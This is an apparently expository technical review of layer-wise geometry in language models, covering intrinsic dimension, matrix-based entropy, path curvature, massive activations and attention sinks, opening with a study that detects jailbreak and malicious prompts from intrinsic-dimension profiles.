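Viswanathan and colleagues tested whether ID profiles could be used to recognise malicious prompts before the model answers, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules. They computed each prompt's ID at every layer of Llama and trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on these values. They used prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens from three public datasets. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on tuned-lens entropy and ran two existing safety models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma.

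| Dataset | ID profile | Tuned-lens entropy | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | ID profile, 100–200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 94% | 96% | 64% | 58% | 79% |
| Jailbreak | 92% | 65% | 53% | 52% | 60% |
| Attack | 90% | 98% | 80% | 67% | 89% |

The comparison favours the ID classifier because it learned from examples in each dataset, while the safety models applied their own general policies. The ID classifier also works less well on short prompts, where ID estimates are noisier, though noise is probably not the only reason. On the Jailbreak data, its accuracy rose from 68% for prompts of 400 to 500 tokens to 92% for prompts of 500 to 1,000, while the entropy classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 65%. These opposite changes suggest that the longer and shorter prompts differ in more than length.

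Another problem with the Attack dataset is that its source contains only jailbreaks, so the researchers took the benign examples from the Pile. A classifier could score well by distinguishing chatbot instructions from web pages, code and research papers, without detecting malice. This is a serious possibility because ID varies so much with genre. Viswanathan and colleagues report that classifiers trained on the Attack or Malicious data also transferred well to the other datasets, which makes it less likely that the Pile texts explain the whole result.

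*Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) found that token-level intrinsic dimension averaged about 10 for most datasets and overlapped heavily between benign and adversarial prompts. Both this finding and the classifier's result can be correct, because the classifier uses the whole profile across layers rather than an average. A stronger test would use benign and malicious requests with the same format, length and subject.

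## Entropy and path curvature across the layers of Pythia

In Pythia, matrix-based entropy and path curvature dip in the middle layers, whereas the intrinsic dimension (ID) of a single text peaks in the early to middle layers. These results are compatible because the three measures capture different properties of the cloud of token activations.

### Calculating matrix-based entropy

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, used matrix-based entropy to compare the layers of several kinds of model. The calculation starts with a matrix $Z$ that has one row for each of a text's $N$ token vectors. The Gram matrix $K = ZZ^\top$ contains the dot product of every pair of tokens. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are the amounts of squared length that fall on each principal direction of the cloud. Dividing them by their sum gives shares $p_i$ that add up to 1, and the entropy is

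$$S_1 = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

Suppose a text has four tokens whose vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The four eigenvalues are equal, so each share is 0.25 and the entropy is $\ln 4 = 1.39$. The exponential of the entropy is 4, the number of directions in use. If one vector grows to length 10, the eigenvalues become 100, 1, 1 and 1, the entropy falls to 0.16, and its exponential falls to 1.18. The entropy is almost the same if all four vectors keep length 1 but point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 between each pair. Low entropy can therefore mean that the token vectors point in similar directions or that one of them is much longer than the others.

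A single long vector has little effect on GRIDE's estimate of intrinsic dimension (ID). In a text of 1,024 tokens, a very distant token changes its own distance ratio but is not among the other tokens' near neighbours, so ID can be high in a layer where entropy is low.

The highest possible entropy for a text of $N$ tokens is $\ln N$, as long as $N$ is no larger than the number of coordinates in each vector. This maximum is 3.4 for 30 tokens and 6.9 for 1,024, so raw values are comparable only between texts of similar length.

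Skean and colleagues call the entropy of one text's token vectors prompt entropy. To compute dataset entropy, they average the token vectors of each text and apply the same formula to the averages. The two can differ widely. For example, if all the tokens within each text point the same way but every text has its own direction, prompt entropy is zero and dataset entropy is high. Dataset entropy is also computed on different vectors from most dataset-level ID estimates, which use each text's last token instead of the average.

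Effective rank is a closely related count of directions. It is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values (the square roots of the eigenvalues), normalized to sum to 1. Singular values of 2 and 1 have shares of 2/3 and 1/3, which gives an effective rank of 1.89. The corresponding eigenvalues are 4 and 1, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, so $\exp(S_1)$ is 1.65. Squaring makes unequal shares more unequal, so effective rank is never below $\exp(S_1)$. Skean and colleagues reverse this inequality in a theorem, but the error does not affect their layer profiles, which use the entropy itself.

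### The dip in the middle layers

Skean and colleagues measured prompt entropy in Pythia-410M, Mamba-370M and BERT on Wikipedia passages of at least 30 tokens. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. BERT is a transformer trained to fill in missing words, and its tokens can attend to text on both sides.

Entropy dips strongly in the middle layers of Pythia, and among models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the dip is deeper in larger ones. Mamba's curve is flatter, and BERT's entropy stays high throughout. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports a similar dip in effective rank on multiple-choice questions. In all 14 models tested, effective rank falls to a minimum inside the network and then rises. A repeat with 299 to 500 examples per dataset gave the same result for Pythia-2.8B, Qwen2.5-7B and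 Mistral-7B.

Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to training on next-token prediction, which they think leads a model to discard details in its middle layers. AIM, an image model trained to predict the next patch, also has a dip and performs best in its middle layers, while four image transformers with other training objectives keep improving towards the last layer. But Mamba is also trained on next-token prediction and has no deep dip, so this kind of training is not enough to produce one. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) links the dip to massive activations instead.

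To locate the drop within a layer, Skean and colleagues measured entropy after each step of the computation. They found only mild compression in the normalised vectors that enter attention and in the raw outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. Entropy dropped markedly after the model added those outputs to the residual stream. The researchers suggest that the addition filters out noise. Another possible explanation is that one very long vector can dominate the eigenvalues in the residual stream. Normalisation prevents this by giving the token vectors similar lengths. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

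In *Does Representation Matter?*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested how unusual text affects entropy in Pythia-410M. They took 1,000 Wikipedia passages and replaced a growing share of the tokens in each with a token from the same passage, so that "The cat sat on the mat" might become "The cat The on The The". This lowered entropy in the middle layers. Replacing tokens with random vocabulary entries raised it, mainly in the first few layers. Entropy also rose with the length of random texts, but less than proportionally, even after they normalised it for length.

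Some of these differences exist before the model does any processing. Copies of a repeated token share one vector at layer 0 of Pythia, so they occupy only one direction. Random tokens rarely repeat, so their vectors start out more varied. Viswanathan and colleagues found that random words also raise the ID of a single text, so entropy and ID respond similarly here.

An average profile can also hide differences between texts. If half the texts have an entropy of 1 and half have an entropy of 3, the average is 2 even though no text has that entropy. In some middle layers of the transformers, Skean and colleagues found that prompt entropy clustered around two values, especially for conversations from a medical chatbot. Text length, complexity of meaning and overlap with the training data did not explain the split.

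### Whether low-entropy layers give better embeddings

An embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text, for use in tasks such as search. Skean and colleagues took embeddings from every layer and tested them on 32 English tasks from MTEB, a public benchmark. The tasks include classifying texts, grouping them by subject, ranking search results and judging how similar two sentences are. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, with average absolute gains of 2% to 16%. The 2024 paper gives these average scores, where LLM2Vec is a language model adapted to produce embeddings:

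| Model | Last layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 49.8% | 53.3% |
| Mamba-130M | 46.9% | 50.9% |
| LLM2Vec-8B | 64.7% | 66.8% |

The best layer can't score below the last one, because the last layer is among those compared. Picking the best layer after seeing the scores also inflates its gain over the last layer, since some layers score well by luck. Choosing the layer on one set of tasks and testing it on another would give a fairer figure. The gain is less informative than the location of the best layers, which often lie around mid-depth, a pattern luck would not produce.

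Skean and colleagues compared task scores with each measure across the layers of Pythia-410M. Layers with lower entropy and lower curvature tended to score higher. However, the model has only 24 layers, and neighbouring layers have similar hidden states. Any two quantities that change smoothly with depth and reverse direction near the middle will correlate strongly, even if unrelated. These correlations do not show that reducing a layer's entropy would improve its embeddings.

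One correlation runs against the proposed explanation. Skean and colleagues regard it as a strength if two misspelt copies of a text get similar vectors, and they measure this with a score called DiME. DiME had the strongest relationship with performance in Pythia, but the layers that matched the misspelt copies less well did better on the tasks.

Fine-tuning doesn't change entropy in a consistent direction either. Two LLM2Vec models derived from Llama-3-8B became better at matching altered copies of a text, but prompt entropy rose in one and fell in the other. Qwen2.5-Math, which had extra training on mathematics and step-by-step reasoning, had higher entropy than the ordinary Qwen2.5. Skean and colleagues interpret this higher entropy as keeping more context, but they interpret low entropy in Pythia as useful compression. If both high and low entropy can be good, their explanation requires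 an independent way to predict which one a task needs.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) later found poor embeddings in the layers where entropy is lowest. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, they tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 with groups of three sentences. For example, "The dog chased the cat" means the same as "The cat fled from the pursuing dog" but shares more words with "The cat chased the dog". A layer passes if the two sentences with the same meaning are closer to each other than either is to the third.

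With averaged token vectors, the pass rate often dipped at mid-depth and then recovered. Scores on several kinds of MTEB task followed a similar pattern and usually peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the final one. The dip came at 40% to 60% of depth, where entropy reached its minimum and began to rise. Like Skean and colleagues, Rizwan and colleagues found that the last layer is not always best, but they place the best layers later.

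Differences in how researchers read a layer may explain part of the disagreement. *The Router Within* (2026) describes a 64-layer model in which entropy reached its minimum at layer 44, even when the longest token vector in each text was excluded. The researchers searched a library of 4,000 documents by comparing averaged vectors directly. Recall in the top 20 results was 0.50 at layer 44 and 0.92 at layer 60. When they compared vectors using trained projections instead, layer 44 did best of the six layers tested. A low-entropy layer can thus contain useful information that a direct comparison of vectors misses.

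### Path curvature

Entropy ignores word order. Rearranging the rows of $Z$ leaves the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix unchanged. Path curvature uses the order. If $x_k$ is the hidden state of token $k$ at some layer, the step to the next token is $v_k = x_{k+1} - x_k$, and the turn between two steps is the angle

$$c_k = \arccos\left(\frac{v_k \cdot v_{k+1}}{\|v_k\|\,\|v_{k+1}\|}\right).$$

The curvature of a text is the average of these angles. It is 0° for a straight path and 180° for a path that reverses at every step.

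One might expect unrelated tokens to give 90°, since unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular in thousands of dimensions. But two successive steps share a point. If the vectors are perpendicular and have length $r$, then

$$v_k \cdot v_{k+1} = (x_{k+1}-x_k)\cdot(x_{k+2}-x_{k+1}) = -r^2,$$

while each step has squared length $2r^2$. The cosine is $-1/2$ and the angle is 120°. Values below 120° therefore indicate a straighter path than unrelated tokens would give.

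| Path | Average angle |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 0° |
| Each step goes in an unrelated direction | 90° |
| Each vector is a third of the previous one plus an unrelated part, with constant length | 109.5° |
| Each vector is unrelated to the others | 120° |

Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, took this measure from vision research and applied it to language models. They proposed that a model straightens the path so that it can predict the next state by linear extrapolation, or continuing in the same direction. They measured curvature for 8,408 sentences of 6 to 19 words in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. Curvature fell from the first layer to the middle layers, then stayed level for some sentences and rose for others. An untrained copy of the model showed no systematic change.

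Among five GPT-2 models with 82 million to 1.56 billion parameters, curvature dropped more in the larger ones. Skean and colleagues found the same relation between size and curvature in Pythia. When Hosseini and Fedorenko trained a 12-layer model on 1 million words, curvature hardly changed across the layers. It dropped more with 10 million words and more again with 100 million, but training on 1 billion words did not increase the drop further.

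They also gave GPT-2 XL the first three tokens of 5,815 sentences and had it generate the next seven. From about layer 7, its continuations had straighter paths than the original text. This fits the extrapolation hypothesis, but the model always chose the most probable token, which favours common and repetitive wording, and this could also straighten the path.

The angles make literal extrapolation unlikely. In GPT-2 XL they are around 120° at layer 1 and 110° at layer 20. If steps have equal length and turn by 110°, continuing in the same direction misses the next point by 1.6 step lengths, while staying at the current point misses it by 1. One would expect an angle of 110° if each vector kept about a third of the previous one, as in the table. Hosseini and Fedorenko acknowledge that slowly changing context could produce their results. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States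 Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) also reports almost no persistence of direction from one word to the next at the layer it identifies as predictive. Extrapolation could still occur in a few directions that do not show up in an angle computed over all coordinates.

The first token can also distort the average angle in short sentences. If its vector is much longer than the rest, the first angle is about 90° even when the tokens are unrelated. A 12-token sentence has ten angles, so this alone lowers its average by about 3°, a noticeable part of a 10° drop.

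Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, also found straighter paths in the middle layers of Gemma-2-27B, though the effect was weaker in shuffled text. They then gave the model random walks on a hidden grid of 36 words. As the walks grew longer, the model got better at predicting valid next words and its paths became straighter. In question-and-answer tasks with worked examples, however, straightening was inconsistent and unrelated to whether the model could solve the task, so a model can make good predictions without a straighter path.

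### Curvature and uncertainty about the next token

King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tested whether curvature predicts how uncertain a model is at each token. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, not the matrix-based entropy of its hidden states. For each token they averaged the last three angles, which involve five hidden states, and they left out the first few positions, so a long first vector can't affect their result.

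In both GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, curvature was lowest in the middle layers, and it best predicted next-token entropy at about the same depth. In GPT-2 XL the minimum was around layer 23 of 48. Higher curvature went with higher entropy, but the correlation peaked at only about 0.15, so curvature accounts for roughly 2% of the variation in entropy. The lengths of the vectors and of the steps predicted entropy less well or only in later layers. The link between curvature and entropy develops during training.

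King and colleagues then intervened in a middle layer, layer 21 of GPT-2 XL and layer 11 of Pythia-2.8B. They shifted one token's hidden state by a fifth of the distance to the next token's state and let the model complete its computation. They made 300 such shifts per token in each of five sets of directions:

| Direction of the shift | Relation between changes in curvature and uncertainty |
|---|---|
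| Any direction | Not reliable |
| A random plane | Not reliable |
| The two main directions of variation across many texts | Not reliable |
| The two main directions of the text's own steps | Positive |
| The plane of the two most recent steps | Positive and strongest |

King and colleagues conclude that uncertainty depends on curvature along the path the model's states naturally follow. Their experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because the text stays the same. But curvature alone doesn't determine uncertainty, since the five sets still had different effects after the comparison was adjusted to make their curvature changes similar in size. The directions of recent steps also carry information about recent tokens, and changing that information could alter the prediction whether or not the path bends.

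Shifts in early layers had negligible effects. In late layers of Pythia, when shifts along the path raised curvature, they lowered uncertainty instead of raising it. They also scrambled the model's ranking of possible next tokens, so King and colleagues regard this reversal as a sign of general disruption.

In a final experiment, King and colleagues trained some 12-layer models on 100 million tokens with a penalty on curvature in layers 7 and 8, and others with a reward for it. The penalty straightened the paths and slightly lowered next-token entropy on three datasets, while the reward raised entropy on two of them. They analysed only sentences whose curvature had moved in the intended direction in both kinds of model, so the effect on all text could be smaller.

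Validation loss, the average surprisal on held-out text, was about the same with the penalty, the reward or neither, so the models with straighter paths were more confident but no better at prediction. This counts against Hosseini and Fedorenko's suggestion that larger models are better because their paths are straighter, at least for models of this size.

### The path of one input across the layers

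Some studies use "curvature" for the path of one token or text from layer to layer, rather than the path through successive tokens within a layer. Each step is then the update a layer adds to the residual stream. In token order, two successive steps share an activation with opposite signs, which makes the angle expected by chance 120°. Successive layer updates have no such shared term, so unrelated updates are perpendicular and the baseline is 90°, as *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) notes. A turn of 100° is therefore smaller than chance in token order but larger than chance across layers.

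*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) averages the token vectors of each prompt at every layer and measures how sharply the path of these averages turns. It covers GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 30 prompts in each of five groups. The average turn was 41° to 48° for prompts that required several steps of reasoning, 31° to 35° for analogies, and 15° to 18° for small variations in wording. The sharpest turns came about 20% to 45% of the way through the layers.

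Pandey and colleagues suggest that curvature reflects how complex a task is. The groups also differ in wording and possibly in length, either of which can change an average over tokens. Another reason to replicate the paper is that the caption of a plot of how ambiguous words separate across layers refers to "mock data" and gives a ratio of 6.5, while the text reports 5.6 for GPT-2. The three models do not include Pythia, so these angles cannot confirm or contradict the dip in token-order curvature that King and colleagues found in Pythia.

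The two kinds of path can nevertheless change together. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) measured both in a language model processing stories and found that they became straighter at the ends of sentences. Local ID was also highest at the last word of a sentence, so a straighter path does not imply a lower ID, even at the same word.

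## The first token and the drop in entropy

In many language models, the first token's hidden state becomes, within a few layers, hundreds or thousands of times longer than the other tokens' hidden states, and it stays that way through most of the network. A vector this long dominates matrix-based entropy, so it could cause the dip in Pythia's middle layers even if the other tokens' hidden states stay as varied as before.

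### Massive activations and attention sinks

The extra length comes from massive activations, which are extreme values in a few of the vector's coordinates. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early feed-forward blocks add the extreme values to the residual stream. The blocks that follow add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller in the same coordinates, so the extreme values persist. A few blocks near the end of the network cancel the extreme values by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

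The first token develops massive activations because of its position rather than its meaning. In seven models, over 98% of vocabulary entries developed them when placed at the start of a text, but rarely did elsewhere. The first token can attend only to itself, so the output of its attention block is a fixed linear function of its own vector. Sun and colleagues argue that this steers almost any first token towards a direction that a later feed-forward block amplifies. Full stops and line breaks sometimes develop massive activations too, because some early attention heads make them attend mostly to themselves.

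Llama's feed-forward blocks multiply two projections of their input, which makes them strong amplifiers. Pythia's blocks lack this multiplication, but massive activations can occur without it. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different feed-forward blocks, and the largest activation reached 3,369 with an ordinary two-layer block, compared with 3,818 with Llama's design.

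An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of many heads' attention despite having little to do with the text. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so even a head with nothing useful to contribute has to attend to something. According to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), the vectors that heads copy from the start marker are very short, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing. *SinkRouter* (2026) found that, in most layers, heads that give the start marker over 70% of their attention make much smaller updates to the residual stream than heads that give it under 30%.

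Sinks do not depend on a start marker, which Pythia's tokenizer omits by default. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports sinks at the first position in models without this marker. In models that have one, removing it affects only the shallowest layers.

### The jump in six models

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues connected these two phenomena to the entropy dip. They ran 7,500 school mathematics problems and their answers, all from the GSM8K dataset, through six models: Pythia-410M, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-7B and Bloom-1.7B. At each layer they measured entropy, the length of the first token's vector, and the share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention on average.

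Entropy drops and the share of sink heads rises to nearly 1 at the layer where the first token's vector jumps in length, usually one of the first six. In Pythia-410M, the jump comes at layer 5 whatever the input. In Gemma-7B, all token vectors start out long, and the same imbalance develops as every vector except the first shrinks.

From one layer to the next, changes in the first token's length had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy (standard deviation 0.18 across models) and 0.58 with changes in the share of sink heads one layer later (standard deviation 0.25). Llama-3-8B is an outlier that weakens the averages, because its first token is already very long in almost every layer and so changes little. In the other models, a single layer where length and entropy both change sharply can by itself produce a correlation near −1. The −0.9 is therefore good evidence that the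 large changes in length and entropy happen in the same layer, but weak evidence that the smaller changes in other layers are correlated.

### From one long vector to low entropy

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently long first-token vector must lower entropy. In the matrix with one row $x_i$ per token, let $x_0$ be the first token's row, $M = \|x_0\|^2$ its squared length, $R$ the sum of the other rows' squared lengths, and $\theta_i$ the angle between $x_i$ and $x_0$.

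The square of the matrix's largest singular value, $\sigma_1^2$, is the greatest amount of squared length that falls on any one direction. It must be at least the amount that falls on the direction of $x_0$. The first token contributes all of $M$ to that direction, and every other token contributes $\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i$, so

$$\sigma_1^2 \;\ge\; M + \sum_{i\neq 0}\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i \;=\; M + \alpha R.$$

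The alignment $\alpha$ is 0 if the other tokens are all perpendicular to the first and 1 if they all lie along the same line. The total squared length is $M + R$, so the largest direction's share of it is at least

$$p = \frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R}.$$

For a matrix of rank $r$, entropy is highest when the remaining $1-p$ is spread evenly over the other $r-1$ directions. As long as $p$ is at least $1/r$, this gives

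$$S_1 \;\le\; -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)+(1-p)\ln(r-1).$$

Suppose that $M = 99R$, the alignment is zero and the rank is 100. Then $p = 0.99$ and the three terms are 0.010, 0.046 and 0.046, so the entropy can be at most about 0.10 nats. Without this constraint, the maximum is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats.

The table gives the possible range of entropy for several lengths of the first vector in a text of 100 tokens, assuming the other 99 vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to the first. In this case, $M = 99R$ means that the first vector has length 99.

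| Length of first vector | Entropy if the others share one direction | Entropy if the others are all perpendicular to each other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 4.61 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 2.98 |
| 30 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| 99 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0015 |

When all the token vectors are equally long, entropy clearly distinguishes a collapsed cloud of vectors from a varied one, but when the first vector is 99 times as long as the others, entropy differs by only 0.05 between these two extremes. Low entropy in such a layer is therefore not evidence that the model has compressed the text's other tokens.

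Pythia-410M comes close to this extreme. Averaging over 100 web texts, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that $\sigma_1^2$ nearly equals the first token's squared length in layers 5 to 15. The measured entropy in the compressed layers almost matches the upper bound. In earlier layers the bound is far above the measured value, so it does not explain the entropy there.

### Removing the first token's update

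To test cause and effect, the researchers removed the feed-forward block's addition to the first token's vector at the layers where massive activations arise. They kept the attention block's addition and left the other tokens' updates in place. In Llama-3-8B, one removal in the very first layer was enough:

| Llama-3-8B | Normal | With the update removed |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy in the compressed layers | 0.02 | 0.4–0.5 |
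| Share of sink heads | 0.85–1.0 | 0 |
| First token's length relative to the others | Over 100 times | Within 2 times |

The size of this recovery depends on the unit of entropy. The paper gives these values in bits, but it labels similar plots as normalised entropy, which is entropy divided by its maximum. A normalised value of 0.5 is half the maximum, while 0.5 bits would correspond to only 1.4 directions in use. The normalised reading fits much better with the claim that the removal prevents compression.

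Other models needed more than one removal. The researchers removed the update at layers 3 and 4 of Qwen2-7B and at layers 0, 5, 6 and 7 of Pythia-410M, counting from zero after the embedding. Removing it at only one stage restored part of the entropy. In Pythia-410M, they also limited the size of the largest values. A tighter limit raised entropy and generally weakened the sinks, though less predictably. In some models, sinks persisted even after entropy recovered.

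The removals show that the dip depends on the first token's update, as the bound predicts. They don't show how varied the other tokens are in the unaltered model, because heads distribute their attention differently without sinks, which changes the other tokens' vectors in every later layer.

Massive activations and sinks usually occur together, but models can have one without the other. Sun and colleagues trained a model with an extra normalisation after each block. The largest value fell from 3,818 to 520, but the sink ratio, which measures how common sinks are, only fell from 46.0% to 44.7%. Perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. When they replaced normalisation with a function that limits each coordinate separately, the largest value fell to 153 and the sink ratio rose to 61.0%. These results contradict the idea that sinks need massive activations, but not the spectral bound.

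Normalisation also seems to matter in GPT-2. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared GPT-2 Medium with a version without layer normalisation. The first token's length grew from about 500 to 3,600 in the ordinary model but stayed between about 300 and 500 in the other.

### One layer or several

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) traced massive activations to a single layer in each of ten models. It is layer 2 in Mistral-7B, 4 in Qwen2.5-7B, 6 in Llama-3.1-8B and 7 in Qwen3-8B. The ten models do not include OPT or Pythia.

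Shi and colleagues studied layer 7 of Qwen3-4B in most detail. The normalisation before the feed-forward block multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, and at this layer the first token's values are concentrated in coordinates with large scales. The normalised vector is therefore unusually long, and the feed-forward block amplifies it much further. When they removed the feed-forward block, elevated values still appeared in the middle layers but faded in deeper ones. When they removed the normalisation, the massive activation remained but was much smaller. After layer 7, the first token's vector points in nearly the same direction for every text.

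Strong sinks appear from the next layer onward, but the first token already attracts extra attention in layer 7. Attention runs before the feed-forward block in that layer, so the massive activation cannot have caused this extra attention, and part of the sink must originate earlier.

Other results conflict with the single-layer claim. In Qwen2.5-7B, Sun and colleagues found that two feed-forward blocks, in the fourth and fifth layers, introduce massive activations. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, preventing massive activations required removing updates at several layers. In Llama-3-8B, removal at the first layer was enough, whereas Shi and colleagues place the jump at layer 6 in Llama-3.1-8B. These two studies used different versions of Llama and also asked different questions. Shi and colleagues looked for the layer with the sharpest increase, while a removal experiment finds updates that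 the increase depends on. Both results would be correct if an early update prepared a vector that a later block then enlarged.

Shi and colleagues also found that a trained model relies on the first token's vector. When they zeroed the half of its coordinates with the largest values, accuracy on a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 80.3% to 49.2%, about chance. Zeroing random coordinates reduced accuracy to 56.0%. Sun and colleagues trained models without such large values that still predict text well, so this reliance seems to be learned rather than required for language modelling.

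### The proposed three phases

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that massive activations divide a network's depth into three phases:

| Phase | Relative depth | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing | 0–20% | Heads attend broadly, and tokens gather context |
| Compression | 20–85% | The first token dominates, entropy is low, and sinks limit mixing between tokens |
| Refinement | 85–100% | Vector lengths become more equal, entropy recovers, and heads attend to a few specific tokens |

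The change from mixing to compression has the best support. The researchers measured how evenly heads spread their attention, and this score fell from 0.70–0.75 to 0.3–0.4 after the first few layers. Sinks also appear to limit mixing, at least in Gemma-7B. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* reports that omitting the model's start marker makes the token vectors more similar, especially in longer prompts.

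The boundaries between the phases are less convincing. In some models the mixing phase lasts only one layer. The vectors of tokens after the first start to lengthen 40% to 60% of the way through the layers, long before the proposed refinement phase. Bloom, the only one of the six models without rotary position embeddings, returns to broad attention near the end instead of focusing on specific tokens.

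The final recovery is not universal either. In *Surfing the Activation Wave*, Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found that entropy in Qwen3-4B-Instruct falls, rises to 0.469 at layer 28 and then drops to 0.044 in the last layer. Shi and colleagues, whose main model was Qwen3-4B, saw massive activations return in the last two layers. These findings support the link between a long first vector and low entropy, but they contradict the idea that models generally end with a phase of high entropy.

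The account is also meant to explain why different tasks work best at different depths. On the 32 embedding tasks used by Skean and colleagues, average scores peaked at 25% to 75% of depth. Predictions of the next token kept improving up to the last layer, and in the larger models, multiple-choice accuracy hardly rose before 40% to 60% of depth. These results fit the proposal, but the compression phase covers nearly two-thirds of the network, so almost any peak near the middle would fall inside it. The proposal fits less well near the entropy minimum, where Rizwan and colleagues found weak embeddings.

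In *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, Eliasof found that effective rank in Qwen2.5-7B is lowest at a relative depth of about 0.11, while answers read from intermediate layers are most accurate near 0.74. Useful processing evidently continues long after the minimum, but this does not show that the minimum made the later processing possible.

A model can also predict well without a severe drop in entropy. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) compared a standard 2-billion-parameter model with one whose layers narrow to 30% of the usual width at three-quarters of its depth. Normalised entropy fell almost to zero in the middle of the standard model but stayed higher in the narrowed model, which also had a lower loss (2.726 instead of 2.751) and used 2.5% less computation. Part of the difference in entropy may come from the measurement, which included coordinates that bypass the narrow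 layers unchanged and so could carry variety from earlier layers.

### Why intrinsic dimension can peak where entropy dips

Intrinsic dimension (ID) peaks in Pythia's middle layers, while entropy is low in many of the same layers. Two differences in how ID and entropy are usually measured can explain this.

The entropy measurements include the massive first token, but the ID measurements of Cheng and colleagues, and later of Baroni and colleagues, leave it out. The first token can still influence the last token through attention.

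The measures also respond differently to an outlier, which matters because Viswanathan and colleagues found an ID peak in clouds that include the first token. Suppose a text has 1,023 ordinary tokens with an ID of 10 according to TwoNN, so their log ratios add up to 102.3. If we add a first token whose vector is 1,000 times as long as the others, its two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away, so its log ratio is close to zero. The ID estimate becomes 1,024/102.3, or 10.01. The same vector limits entropy to about 0.015, compared with a maximum of 6.9 for 1,024 tokens.

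The arithmetic shows that an ID peak and an entropy dip can occur in the same layer. The claim that the first token's effect is the main reason for the opposite profiles in Pythia is an inference. Confirming it would require measuring both quantities on the same texts, with and without the first token.

### Entropy without the first token

No published study appears to have recomputed Pythia's entropy profile with the first token left out. In the closest test, *The Router Within* left out the longest vector in each text and still found an entropy minimum in another model, which has 64 layers.

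Two other studies changed the calculation but probably did not remove the first token's influence. Eliasof subtracted the average token vector from each token's vector and then scaled the result to length 1. Across 14 models, including several sizes of Pythia, and 12 sets of questions, effective rank was still lowest somewhere between the first and last sampled depths in 91.3% of cases. Without either adjustment, this was true in 85.7% of cases.

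Scaling normally prevents a long vector from dominating, but here the average vector is subtracted before scaling. In a text of 100 tokens, a first vector of length 1,000 gives the average a length of about 10. If the other vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to the first, subtracting the average leaves each with about 99% of its squared length along the first token's direction. After scaling, all 100 vectors lie almost on one line. The first token could therefore still produce the dip in entropy, although no one has tested how often it does.

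When Goel and colleagues kept only the 30% of tokens at which Qwen3-4B-Instruct was least certain what came next, its entropy profile had the same shape as before. This filter probably didn't remove the first token either, because the model has almost no context at that point and its prediction is likely to be uncertain.

Skean and colleagues found mild compression even in normalised vectors, which the first token cannot dominate. So the first token most likely accounts for most of the dip's depth in Pythia, while the other tokens also become somewhat less varied, by an amount that no one has measured.

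## Anisotropy across layers and the disagreement over Pythia

A cloud of hidden states can be anisotropic (spread unevenly across directions) because one vector is extremely long, as with the first token, or because all the vectors point in similar directions. Researchers usually measure anisotropy by the mean cosine similarity between unrelated tokens or by the share of variance along the top direction, and the two measures can give opposite results for the same cloud. This matters for Pythia because some researchers describe its large models as isotropic and others have found them strongly anisotropic.

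### Mean cosine and top share

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Mean cosine is the average over all pairs of $n$ vectors:

$$\bar c = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(x_i,x_j) = \frac{n\|\bar u\|^2-1}{n-1}.$$

Here $\bar u$ is the average of the vectors after scaling each one to length 1. With many vectors, the mean cosine is almost exactly $\|\bar u\|^2$, so it measures how strongly the vectors point in a common direction. If the mean cosine is 0.8, $\bar u$ has length about 0.89, and if it is 0.2, $\bar u$ has length about 0.45.

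To calculate the top share, a researcher first centres the cloud by subtracting its average vector from every vector. With $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ as the singular values of the centred matrix, the top share is

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

It is 1 if all the points lie on a line and $1/d$ if the variance is equal in $d$ directions.

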